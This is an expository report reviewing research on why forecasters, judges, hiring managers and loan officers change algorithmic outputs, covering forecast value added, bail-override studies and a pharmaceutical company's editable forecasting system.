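# Why People in Organizations Change Algorithmic Outputs for Reasons Other Than Accuracy

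## What it means to alter an algorithm's output

Many organizations use software to forecast sales, rate loan applicants or recommend whether a judge should release a defendant before trial, and they let an employee change the result before anyone acts on it. For example, a planner at a manufacturer might receive a forecast of 1,000 units for next month's sales of one product and change it to 1,020, despite knowing of no promotion, price change, lost customer or anything else that the forecasting model missed. The change will probably do little harm, but there is no evident reason to expect it to make the forecast more accurate. Researchers who study companies, courts and banks have therefore looked for other motives: a wish to feel that the result is their own, to look competent, to escape blame or to push a decision in a preferred direction.

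### Forms of alteration

An algorithmic output is any forecast, score, recommendation, text or action that a computer system produces and a person can accept or change. An alteration is any change the person makes to it. The planner's alteration is an adjustment, which moves a number up or down. An override replaces a recommendation with a different decision, as when a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm recommended for release. People can also leave the output intact and attach a note that changes how others read it. A planner who passes on the forecast of 1,000 with the comment "on the cautious side" may lead the factory to make more.

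A person can also change what goes into the algorithm, which is harder to detect afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* describes software at a pharmaceutical company that let forecasters change the forecast itself, the algorithm's parameters or the length of sales history it used. A log of changes to the forecasts would not show changes to the parameters or the sales history.

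Loan officers at a major European bank could change an applicant's rating only by changing the inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) examined 242,011 of the bank's consumer loan applications in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. Officers entered each applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected anything worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could edit the details and request a new rating. In one application from May 2009, for €4,000, the officer entered liabilities of €23,000 and received a 12, one notch worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer then raised the applicant's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, which produced an 11. A third attempt, with liabilities of €19,000, failed, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

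Human oversight is an arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. A familiar failure is rubber-stamping, in which the overseer approves outputs without examining them. An overseer who frequently alters outputs is not just approving them, but whether the changes are useful depends on why the overseer makes them.

### Why people alter outputs

The best reason to alter an algorithm's output is private information, which is something relevant that the person knows but that isn't in the algorithm's data. For example, a planner who has just learned of a promotion should raise the forecast. *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, gives the standard advice, which is to adjust only when there is important information from outside the model.

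People may also wrongly believe they have good grounds for changing an output. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied four British-based companies whose forecasters adjusted, on average, about three quarters of their statistical forecasts. The forecasters had an explanation for every movement in a sales graph, even random ones, which made them overconfident about their changes. Making adjustments can strengthen the mistaken belief, because people who put skill and effort into a task tend to think they control its outcome. Algorithm aversion can also lead to mistaken beliefs. It is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than people. In an experiment by Önkal and colleagues that Fildes and Goodwin cite, people made larger changes to a forecast they thought came from an algorithm than to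 an identical one they thought came from a human expert.

Private information and mistaken belief can feel the same to the person who has them, so researchers have to tell them apart by checking whether people's changes improve on the algorithm's output. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The better judges seemed to use relevant private information more and to overreact less to striking events, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 demand forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that forecasters effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked.

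In both of these cases, the person is trying to get the answer right. A person or organization may instead alter an output because the alteration itself benefits them, without expecting it to produce a better result. Such an alteration is called a performative intervention. This report is about these interventions, and private information and mistaken belief matter here mainly because an observer can easily confuse them with performative ones.

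An experiment can isolate such a benefit by changing what people stand to gain without changing what they know. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorize blurred images with AI recommendations. An evaluator scored the workers, and the scores influenced who would get more work. In one condition the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy, and in the other the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. When switching was visible, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The images and the AI were the same in both conditions, so overconfidence and algorithm aversion cannot easily account for the gap. Almog attributes it to image concerns, worries about what relying on an algorithm tells others about one's skill, effort or judgment. The benefit need not be money. In a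 companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the intervention had no monetary or reputational consequences, and participants still relied less on the AI and performed worse.

Outside experiments, a person can have several motives for a single change. The research survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists important extra information, lost trust after a rare large error, a sense of ownership and a wish to justify one's role as reasons for adjusting the same kind of forecast. A planner who knows of a promotion worth 50 units might add 70, and a record of the final number would not show that only 50 of those units were based on the information.

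### Measuring what an alteration adds

Forecast value added (FVA) is the percentage by which human adjustment reduces forecast error compared with the unadjusted forecast. To calculate it, an analyst first takes each product's mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in units regardless of direction, and divides the figure for the adjusted forecasts by the figure for the unadjusted ones. Then:

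FVA = (1 − R) × 100%

where R is the geometric mean of those ratios across products. Suppose there are three products, with ratios of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0: adjustment cut the error by a tenth on one product, raised it by a fifth on another and made no difference to the last. Their product is 1.08, the cube root of 1.08 is 1.026, and FVA is −2.6%. The adjustments added error.

Davydenko and Fildes (2013) devised the measure behind this formula in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*. They chose the geometric mean because an ordinary average of the ratios gives losses more weight than equivalent gains. If adjustment halves the error on one product and doubles it on another, the ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, which looks like a loss, but their geometric mean is 1. Their version also weights each product by its number of forecasts. If the first product in the earlier example had twice as many forecasts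 as each of the others, R would be 0.993 and FVA would turn slightly positive, at 0.7%.

The choice of error measure can also reverse the conclusion about whether adjustments improve accuracy. At a maker of household and personal care products, Davydenko and Fildes found that the average percentage error rose from 47.9% to 56.9% after adjustment, while their own measure showed a 10% improvement. Percentage errors become very large when actual sales are low, and the most damaging upward adjustments tended to occur in those months.

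Companies often use the term FVA more loosely. Gilliland's *FVA* (2013) defines it as the change in any performance metric caused by one step or participant in the process, calculated as a simple difference. If the average percentage error rises from 40% to 42% after managers' changes, FVA is −2%, whereas the ratio method would give −5%. Gilliland also warns that small differences may be due to chance.

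FVA measures the result of an adjustment, so it cannot show why the planner made it. If the planner's product happens to sell 1,030 units, the groundless change from 1,000 to 1,020 cuts the error from 30 units to 10. The change reduces the error whenever sales exceed 1,010, which happens in a little under half of all months if sales spread evenly around 1,000. Small adjustments that help about half the time may therefore contain no information.

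### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the patterns that different motives should leave in the figures people report. Let s be the algorithm's forecast, e the person's own best estimate, and a the figure they report. Reporting a figure other than e carries a penalty of w(a − e)², where w is the weight the person gives to accuracy. They choose the a that maximizes any private benefit minus this penalty.

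Without a private payoff, a person's best choice is to report their own estimate, so a = e. Private information and mistaken beliefs both move that estimate, e, away from the algorithm's output, s, but the person still reports what they believe. A private payoff moves the report, a, away from e.

Suppose a planner gets a fixed benefit k from any change others can see, perhaps because it shows that the planner has done some work, and let m be the smallest change anyone would notice. The planner has no private information, so e = s. Leaving the forecast alone yields zero, and changing it by d units, where d is at least m, yields k − wd². Because k is fixed and the penalty wd² grows with d, the best visible change is the smallest one, d = m, and the planner makes it whenever k is greater than wm². With m = 20 and w = 0.1, the penalty is 40, so if k is above 40, the planner changes a forecast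 of 1,000 to 1,020 or 980, which are equally good choices. Over hundreds of products, this produces many small changes with no consistent direction. Large, well-founded changes stay the same, because a planner who does have private information gets k by reporting it.

Fildes and Goodwin saw something like this in their four companies. Many adjustments were tiny, as if forecasters wanted to leave a "calling card" to show that they were still doing their job, while large adjustments tended to improve accuracy. Their explanation is that a large change takes courage, since senior managers may notice if it goes wrong, so people make one only for good reason. Small changes can also be legitimate, as when a forecaster hedges on unreliable news. Hedging is a less convincing explanation for a consultant's anecdote in the same article. The consultant found that review meetings adjust more of the forecasts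 that come up early and approve later ones unchanged, once those present feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. An explicit rule can also create the fixed benefit from making a change. Gilliland describes "frivolous" adjustments at the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic, which salespeople made simply because the process required changes.

Now let the payoff grow with the size of the change, at b per unit upward. An operations department that fears running out of stock has an interest of this kind; sales staff whose rewards depend on beating the forecast have the opposite one. The person maximizes

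b(a − s) − w(a − e)²

The slope of this expression with respect to a is b − 2w(a − e). It is zero at the maximum, which gives

a = e + b/(2w)

The report carries a bias of b/(2w), or −b/(2w) if the payoff is for lower numbers. With b = 4 and w = 0.1, the bias is 20 units, and 1,000 again becomes 1,020. Because both payoffs can produce this change, telling them apart requires a series of forecasts. The payoff per unit shifts every forecast in the same direction, including the well-informed ones, so a planner who rightly expects 1,200 reports 1,220. The two payoffs also respond differently when accuracy matters more. Doubling w halves the directional bias to 10 units but doesn't remove it. Under the fixed payoff, doubling w raises the accuracy penalty for the smallest visible change from 40 to 80, so everyone whose payoff lies between those figures stops altering forecasts.

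A consistent bias is weak evidence of self-interest, because the person may be estimating something other than the most likely outcome. Forecasters at the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study raised figures from, for example, 500 to 550 because they wanted enough stock for all but the most extreme demand. Their upward adjustments doubled the measured error but served a business purpose. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reviews experiments in which targets for product availability influenced people's forecasts even when they were clearly instructed, and paid, to predict demand alone. Before inferring self-interest, an analyst has to rule out habits like this one and the possibility that errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

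Sometimes nearly all the gain from changing an output comes from crossing a cut-off, as it did for the bank's loan officers. They earned a bonus of up to 25% of salary that depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. The average fee for a successful loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better. Berg and colleagues found that repeat ratings jumped exactly at the cut-off, and when the bank tightened it from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved to 11. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with default rates 10–15% higher, which would not be expected if officers had only been correcting typing errors. The later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), likewise concludes that incentives tied to volume led officers to manipulate ratings.

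| Source of the alteration | Expected pattern | Expected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Size and direction follow real events | Improves, most for large changes |
| Overconfidence or optimism | Changes follow random swings, or lean toward good news | Worsens |
| Algorithm aversion | Changes grow after a conspicuous error by the algorithm | Worsens where the algorithm is the better forecaster |
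| Fixed payoff for a visible change | Many changes of the smallest noticeable size, in either direction | Slightly worsens |
| Payoff per unit | The same shift on every forecast, in one direction | Adds a steady bias |
| Payoff at a cut-off | Changes cluster around the line and move with it | Cases that barely pass turn out worse |

Overrides are yes-or-no choices, so a private payoff affects how readily people depart from a recommendation. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own answer is at most κ, the probability that the AI is right. If the evaluator penalizes reliance on the AI, the threshold drops to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty measured in units of accuracy. The workers had read that the AI was right 85% of the time. A worker who feared a penalty worth ten percentage points would keep any answer they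 were more than 75% sure of, which lowers their expected accuracy when their confidence is between 75% and 85%.

The payoff can also discourage useful overrides. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. Suppose wrongly jailing a defendant counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing one counts as 4. A judge who weighs only those harms releases anyone whose risk of offending or failing to appear is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a bad release against a recommendation to jail adds a personal penalty of 5 for the judge, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. Defendants between the two limits then stay in jail even though the judge's own information favours release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright)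 found a related effect in real bail hearings, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge.

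## How often staff alter outputs and what happens to accuracy

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment*, asked 60 of the sales forecasters they surveyed about their aims, and 93% agreed that their main objective was to make forecasts as accurate as their resources allowed. But Fildes and Goodwin also found that forecasters often changed their software's figures, and that many never checked whether the changes helped.

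The published version of *Against Your Better Judgment* covers 149 forecasters, and the working paper covers 120, most of them in the United States. On average, respondents used a statistical method alone for only a quarter of their forecasts and judgment alone for another quarter. For the rest, they combined the two, either by adjusting the statistical forecast (33%) or by averaging it with their own (18%). They most often cited promotions and price changes as important reasons for using judgment. These are sound reasons if the software has no data on them.

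About 69% of respondents said they recorded their reasons for adjusting, but only 53% said they ever reviewed whether adjustments improved accuracy. Of those who did, 4% reported a loss of accuracy, and 69% reported that adjustments cut the percentage error by at least five points. Fildes and Goodwin had measured smaller gains, of 2.6 to 5 points, in the records of three manufacturers. They also found that people at the companies they visited often wrote down their reasons in unintelligible shorthand. At one company, the forecasters did not know that their software was less accurate than assuming that the next period's sales would equal the last one's. The survey may understate these problems, since people who attend forecasting conferences probably care more than most about good practice.

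### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Company records are more reliable than forecasters' own assessments. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from the four British-based companies described earlier. Staff at the food manufacturer adjusted 91% of their forecasts. Those at the retailer adjusted only 8%, but Fildes and Goodwin point out that the retailer's four forecasters made more than 26,000 forecasts a week and probably had no time to adjust more. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

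At the three manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. At the retailer, where forecasters often considered stock levels, upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. Small adjustments often made forecasts worse, so the companies would have lost little by not making them.

Downward adjustments were much more likely than upward ones to improve accuracy. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. For example, a forecaster might raise a figure from 600 units to 650, and the company then sells 580. If a statistical forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, uninformed changes will go the wrong way about half the time, so the upward adjustments probably contained some information. But a forecaster can also adjust in the right direction and go too far. If the company had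 sold 610 units, the change from 600 to 650 would have increased the error from 10 units to 40.

Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, adjustment would have cut the average percentage error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. This may exaggerate the harm from upward adjustments, since low sales inflate percentage errors. They checked whether forecasters had misjudged when promotions would take effect and found no evidence of it. They think optimism is the most likely explanation, and that enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing may have encouraged it.

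Managers at a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands departed from their software's forecasts about as often as the food manufacturer's staff did. Each month, headquarters used a statistical package to forecast sales of each product and sent the results to local managers, who submitted their own forecasts. *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) compared the two sets of forecasts for 37 countries. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a distinct product in a company's inventory.) The managers' forecasts differed from the model's in about 90% of cases and tended to be higher.

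The differences were also largely predictable. A manager's earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight as the model's past errors in predicting the next adjustment. If managers had mainly been responding to one-off news that the model lacked, their past adjustments should have been a much poorer guide. The pattern looks like habit, but some managers may not have been adjusting the model's forecast at all. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) cites a survey in which 22 of 42 such experts said they did not use the model's forecast as an input. Someone who ignores the model and uses another method will differ from it consistently without meaning to change its output.

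Franses and Legerstee (2010) found in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality* that the managers' forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's and more often worse, because managers gave their own contribution too much weight. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) found that this overweighting was greatest for the forecast horizon that mattered most to the managers. Giving less weight to the managers' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate. For example, if a manager raised a forecast from 1,000 to 1,200, raising it to 1,100 might have been more accurate.

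Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) write in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* that adjustments to computer-based forecasts "remain very common". In the forecasts that Fildes and colleagues pooled in 2025, adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. Forecasters appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value.

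### Judges who override bail recommendations

A company eventually learns how much it sold, so an analyst can measure the accuracy of both the software's forecast and the adjusted one. Accuracy is harder to measure for decisions about people. If a bail judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended for release, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed an offence. Angelova and colleagues developed a method for handling this problem and applied it to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020.

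The city's algorithm gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that they would not mistake strictness for poor judgment. A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does, comes out level with it. For judge j, the effect of discretion is

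Δⱼ = Mⱼ − A(Rⱼ)

where Rⱼ is the share of defendants the judge releases and Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among them, meaning the share who then miss court or face a new arrest. A(Rⱼ) is the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. A positive Δⱼ means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

Court records give Rⱼ and Mⱼ directly but not A(Rⱼ), because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. To estimate A(Rⱼ), the researchers relied on the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges within each shift, so judges saw similar mixes of defendants. For all defendants at or below a given risk score, they plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against that judge's release rate for the group. They drew a line through the points and extended it to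 a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people judges had detained. Repeating this for different risk-score cutoffs gave the algorithm's expected performance across the range of judges' release rates.

For example, the algorithm recommended release for just over 80% of defendants, and the researchers estimated that 13.8% of that group would miss court or face a new arrest. If a hypothetical judge released the same share of defendants and 17% of them did so, the judge's Δ would be 3.2 percentage points.

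On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. The same comparison showed that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also estimated that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is imprecise (its standard error is 14 points). Releasing everyone would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the actual rate of 15.9% among released defendants. But total misconduct would have been higher, because judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with about 15 if everyone had been released.

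These results depend on extending the lines correctly. Without the near-random assignment or any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When the researchers more cautiously extended each line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and used best- and worst-case values for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. Judges' performance was also fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.64 between their earlier and later cases after adjusting for noise. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the version published online in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

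The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not use the number of overrides to identify which judges were making good ones.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Hiring managers who override test results more often also tend to get worse outcomes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green (highest potential), yellow or red (lowest), but managers could still hire anyone they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem, since half the workers who left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test increased the time new workers stayed by about 25%.

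To measure how often managers overruled the test, the researchers counted, for each person hired, one exception for every applicant with a better colour who was not hired. They then divided the total by the maximum possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. For example, if five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, a manager who hires two greens and a yellow makes three exceptions, because three greens are left unhired. Hiring both reds and a yellow would have made 19, the maximum, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average across the firms' applicant pools was 22%.

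Among the 445 managers, those with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

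The main weakness of the data is that they include hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined the job would seem to have overruled the test. Unattractive workplaces might have more of these refusals and also lose workers faster, so the researchers compared managers at the same location. *Discretion in Hiring* appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018 with the same conclusion, that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

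### Child welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

Overrides can also protect people from a faulty algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked some high-risk calls as "mandatory" investigations, which screeners could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because a fault had fed the tool incorrect data, including false zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

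Screeners often made the right decision despite a wrong score. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with scores that were too low to investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They sent 66% of all calls marked mandatory to investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. The investigations supported the screeners' judgment. Of the investigated calls in the 11-to-15 group, caseworkers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the rest.

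The screeners did take the tool into account. After its introduction, the share of calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners could catch errors because they had information from the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct data. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions without a score. The bail judges probably had less to add. According to Angelova and colleagues, judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes.

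The findings on judges and screeners are compatible because the studies tested different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners were more likely to override a score when bad data had distorted it, not whether they improved on correct scores. The same staff could be good at catching faulty scores and still do worse than a properly working algorithm.

### Inferring motive from accuracy

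Two people can make the same damaging change for different reasons. Suppose two planners each raise a forecast from 1,000 to 1,100, and the company sells 1,000. One planner overestimated the effect of a promotion. The other expected sales of 1,000 but wanted to please the sales director. The company's records would look identical, because they contain the algorithm's forecast (s in the earlier model), the reported figure (a) and the outcome, but not what the planner believed (e).

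Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own model of hiring. In slightly different notation, a manager's payoff from hiring an applicant is

U = (1 − k)q + kb

where q is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager to the applicant, and k is the weight the manager gives to b. The researchers allow b to be either a private preference, such as a liking for people with the same interests, or a mistake, such as overconfidence after an interview. Both lead to more exceptions and worse hires, so the link between exceptions and early departures cannot distinguish between them.

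Angelova and colleagues did more to rule out the possibility that judges had other aims. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent offences, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The result also held among defendants of different races, ages and education levels. So the judges were probably not just pursuing some other public goal at the expense of accuracy.

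The judges may still have been protecting themselves. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the less accurate judges reduced their release rates for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more accurate judges barely changed theirs. The researchers interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. But the less accurate judges might also have become more afraid of being blamed if another release turned out badly.

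The forecasting evidence is just as ambiguous. A planner who makes many small changes may want to look busy, or may see patterns in random movements. In the 2007 survey, 57% of respondents said senior managers changed their forecasts, in 29% of cases without consulting them. Fildes and Goodwin suspect political reasons and doubt the managers had extra information, especially when they consulted nobody. But a senior manager could know about a deal that the forecaster doesn't.

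To identify a motive, researchers need to find out what the person believed or change what the person stands to gain. They could ask planners for a confidential estimate and compare it with the official forecast the planners submit afterward. They could also vary who sees the change, as Almog did with the freelancers, or look for a jump at a cut-off that affects pay, as Berg and colleagues did at the bank. Interviews and observation can reveal reasons that nobody would write in a log, though people may not admit to an unflattering motive or even be aware of it.

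## Changing a forecast to make it one's own

A planner who presents a sales forecast at a meeting may have to explain why it is rising and defend the production plan that depends on it. This is easier if the planner has worked on the number. Forecasting software often produces figures without reasons, while people know the reasons for their own opinions. Fildes and Goodwin cite research by Yaniv and Kleinberger suggesting that this is why people trust their own beliefs over advice. Someone who has to defend or act on a forecast may therefore change it until it feels like their own. Forecasting researchers call this motive ownership.

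A change that gives someone ownership of a forecast can also improve it. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, write that a user "claims ownership" of a forecast by reviewing and possibly adjusting it in light of their intuition, experience and information. For example, a planner who adjusts a forecast to account for news of a promotion makes it both more personal and more accurate.

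People who change a forecast to make it their own, unlike those who want to impress colleagues, don't need anyone else to notice the change. A planner might feel more comfortable with 1,020 units than with the software's 1,000 even if nobody else saw the original figure. In the earlier model, the fixed benefit k would then come from making the change itself. People might also get this benefit before the forecast exists, by choosing the method or the data behind it.

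### A forecasting system that everyone could edit

Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (2021) describes a company whose whole forecasting process gave people this kind of control. It is the pharmaceutical company mentioned earlier, which held 17 forecast review meetings a month. The company was the British subsidiary of an American firm and sold medicines for people and animals. Starting in 2004, two or three researchers visited it over about six months. They watched two review meetings and interviewed seven people involved in forecasting, from a finance manager to a student on a year's placement. They also interviewed two of the software's developers and analysed more than 3,000 of the company's forecasts. Fourteen years after the first visits, they returned to see what had changed.

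The company had bought its forecasting software in about 1997. Before that, staff made their own forecasts, often by drawing a line on a printed sales graph with a ruler. A group of middle managers chose the software over two alternatives by nine votes to one, mainly because it seemed easy to use. The sales and marketing staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts. By 2004 the company had long since lost the manual, and one forecaster admitted not knowing how the software calculated its figures.

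The forecasts covered sales two months ahead and went through two rounds of changes. In the first round, three logistics managers prepared baseline forecasts for about 350 products. A baseline was supposed only to extend the past pattern of sales. The software could only extend trends in a straight line, but the managers believed that sales of most medicines followed a curve. Sales grow slowly while doctors or vets start to prescribe a drug, level off, then fall when the patent expires and cheaper copies appear. So the managers tried different lengths of sales history, usually two years but sometimes as little as six months, until the line fitted recent sales closely. They often also dragged the line with the mouse until the forecast "looked right".

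In the second round, product managers and staff from logistics, market research, finance and the commercial department reviewed the baselines. The official purpose was to add market intelligence, such as news about a competitor. Managers spent 80 hours a month in these meetings, or about 14 minutes on each of the 350 products. At a meeting on animal medicines, the forecasts were based almost entirely on the product manager's knowledge of the market, and nobody challenged them. At a meeting on a medicine for people, the managers wanted an explanation for every change in the last three months of sales. One person said that sales were high in November because the company always did better that month, then remembered that it hadn't the year before.

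The managers had kept no record of the software's original forecasts, so they could not check whether their first round of changes helped. Fildes and Goodwin reconstructed the missing forecasts with a similar program, using 24 months of sales data for 136 products. The median percentage error was 14.5% for the managers' baselines and 14.8% for the reconstructed ones. According to a blog post from the statistical software company SAS, *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), an earlier draft of the study had found the managers' baselines slightly less accurate. The gap is small, it changed direction between drafts, and the reconstruction is only an estimate, so refitting the baselines probably made little difference to accuracy, and its main drawback was the time it took the managers.

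The review meetings had a larger effect. Managers adjusted 62% of the baselines, and although only 51.3% of these adjustments improved accuracy, overall FVA was 5.2%. Downward adjustments had an FVA of 20.1%, while upward ones had an FVA of −10.7% and made forecasts worse whether large or small. For upward adjustments of 50–100%, however, the accepted manuscript gives an FVA of −26.3% in the text and −9.9% in a table, and its counts of upward and downward adjustments add up to more than the total number of adjusted forecasts. These inconsistencies make the exact sizes of the results less reliable than their signs.

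The first round fits the ownership motive better than the second. The logistics managers were reworking sales data that the software already had, and gained little or no accuracy. At the meetings, people contributed some real information, especially when they lowered a forecast.

### Who gained from the editing

Fildes and Goodwin concluded that each group they examined had an interest in keeping the software's forecasts easy to edit. Product managers gained prestige by showing that they knew their markets, and could try to push forecasts in directions that suited them. Logistics managers had to present baseline forecasts to colleagues who did not accept that some movements in sales were random. They could refit the trend line so that the forecast followed recent sales closely and looked credible.

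Senior managers wanted a modern system that produced forecasts on time, and they wanted the product managers to take part. Software that displayed forecasts on a screen and let a group change them on the spot suited both aims. One logistics manager recalled that logistics had once owned the forecasting process while marketing owned the forecasts. Senior management had since insisted that everyone at the review meetings jointly own and agree on the forecasts.

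The vendor could sell the same standard package to many companies and leave each customer to adapt the forecasts by hand. One of its developers said the vendor would add a feature for a customer only if the customer helped pay for it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that editing also made customers less likely to blame the software for errors. That helped keep the software in use, and customers who kept using it paid for maintenance and upgrades.

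Fildes and Goodwin argue that the software's inability to draw curves made it more attractive to customers, because it gave the managers a pretext for changing forecasts for other reasons. The managers' corrections to the straight lines did little to improve accuracy, which supports this argument. So does their scepticism when one of the researchers suggested that the company needed software that could model product life cycles, since such software would have removed the problem they said they were correcting.

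However, the managers may have believed that their corrections worked, or wanted to avoid the cost and disruption of a new system. Nobody told Fildes and Goodwin that the straight lines were an excuse, and they acknowledge that their conclusions depend partly on how they interpreted the interviews and meetings.

The managers also seem to have wanted control of the forecasts more than credit for them. They called the final figures the "System forecasts", even though people had changed most of them, which let the managers present their own judgment as the output of an advanced system. Ownership here means deciding the number, whether or not anyone knows who decided it.

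The arrangement ended because the wider company wanted all its regions to use the same software. In 2011 it set up a central team to check and combine the regions' forecasts, and in 2013 it adopted a planning package from SAP. The British subsidiary kept using its old system until 2015. Nobody compared the accuracy of alternative algorithms before choosing the new one. The SAP package stopped forecasters from changing the algorithm's parameters, but they could still change its forecasts. One manager who led the project estimated that forecasts for established products were now "70% statistics and 30% management judgment". The manager also believed that the average percentage error had fallen by about seven points, but had no data to support this.

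### The reasons forecasters give

In *User Perspective in Judgmental Adjustments*, Gönül (2007) surveyed 124 people in Turkey who used financial forecasts at work, most often forecasts of exchange rates. They rated how important various reasons were for adjusting a forecast or leaving it alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. Gaining control of the forecast and taking responsibility for it averaged 5.33 as a reason to adjust, slightly more than adding one's own knowledge and experience (5.15). Avoiding responsibility averaged only 3.97 as a reason not to adjust. The most important reason to adjust, at 5.76, was that the explanation supplied with the forecast was not persuasive, which fits the idea that people want a number they can defend.

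These ratings do not show how many adjustments were performative. The survey asked about control and responsibility in a single item, so a person who only felt accountable for the outcome might rate it as highly as one who enjoyed shaping the forecast. Almost half of the respondents were partners or owners of their companies, who are usually responsible for the result. The forecasts also came from sources outside the company, such as banks, and some may have been another person's opinion rather than an algorithm's output.

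About 87% of respondents believed that adjusting forecasts improved accuracy at least occasionally, but only 35.5% used any feedback on their forecasts. Without it, many would have had no reliable way to tell whether their adjustments had helped or had only made the forecast feel more like their own.

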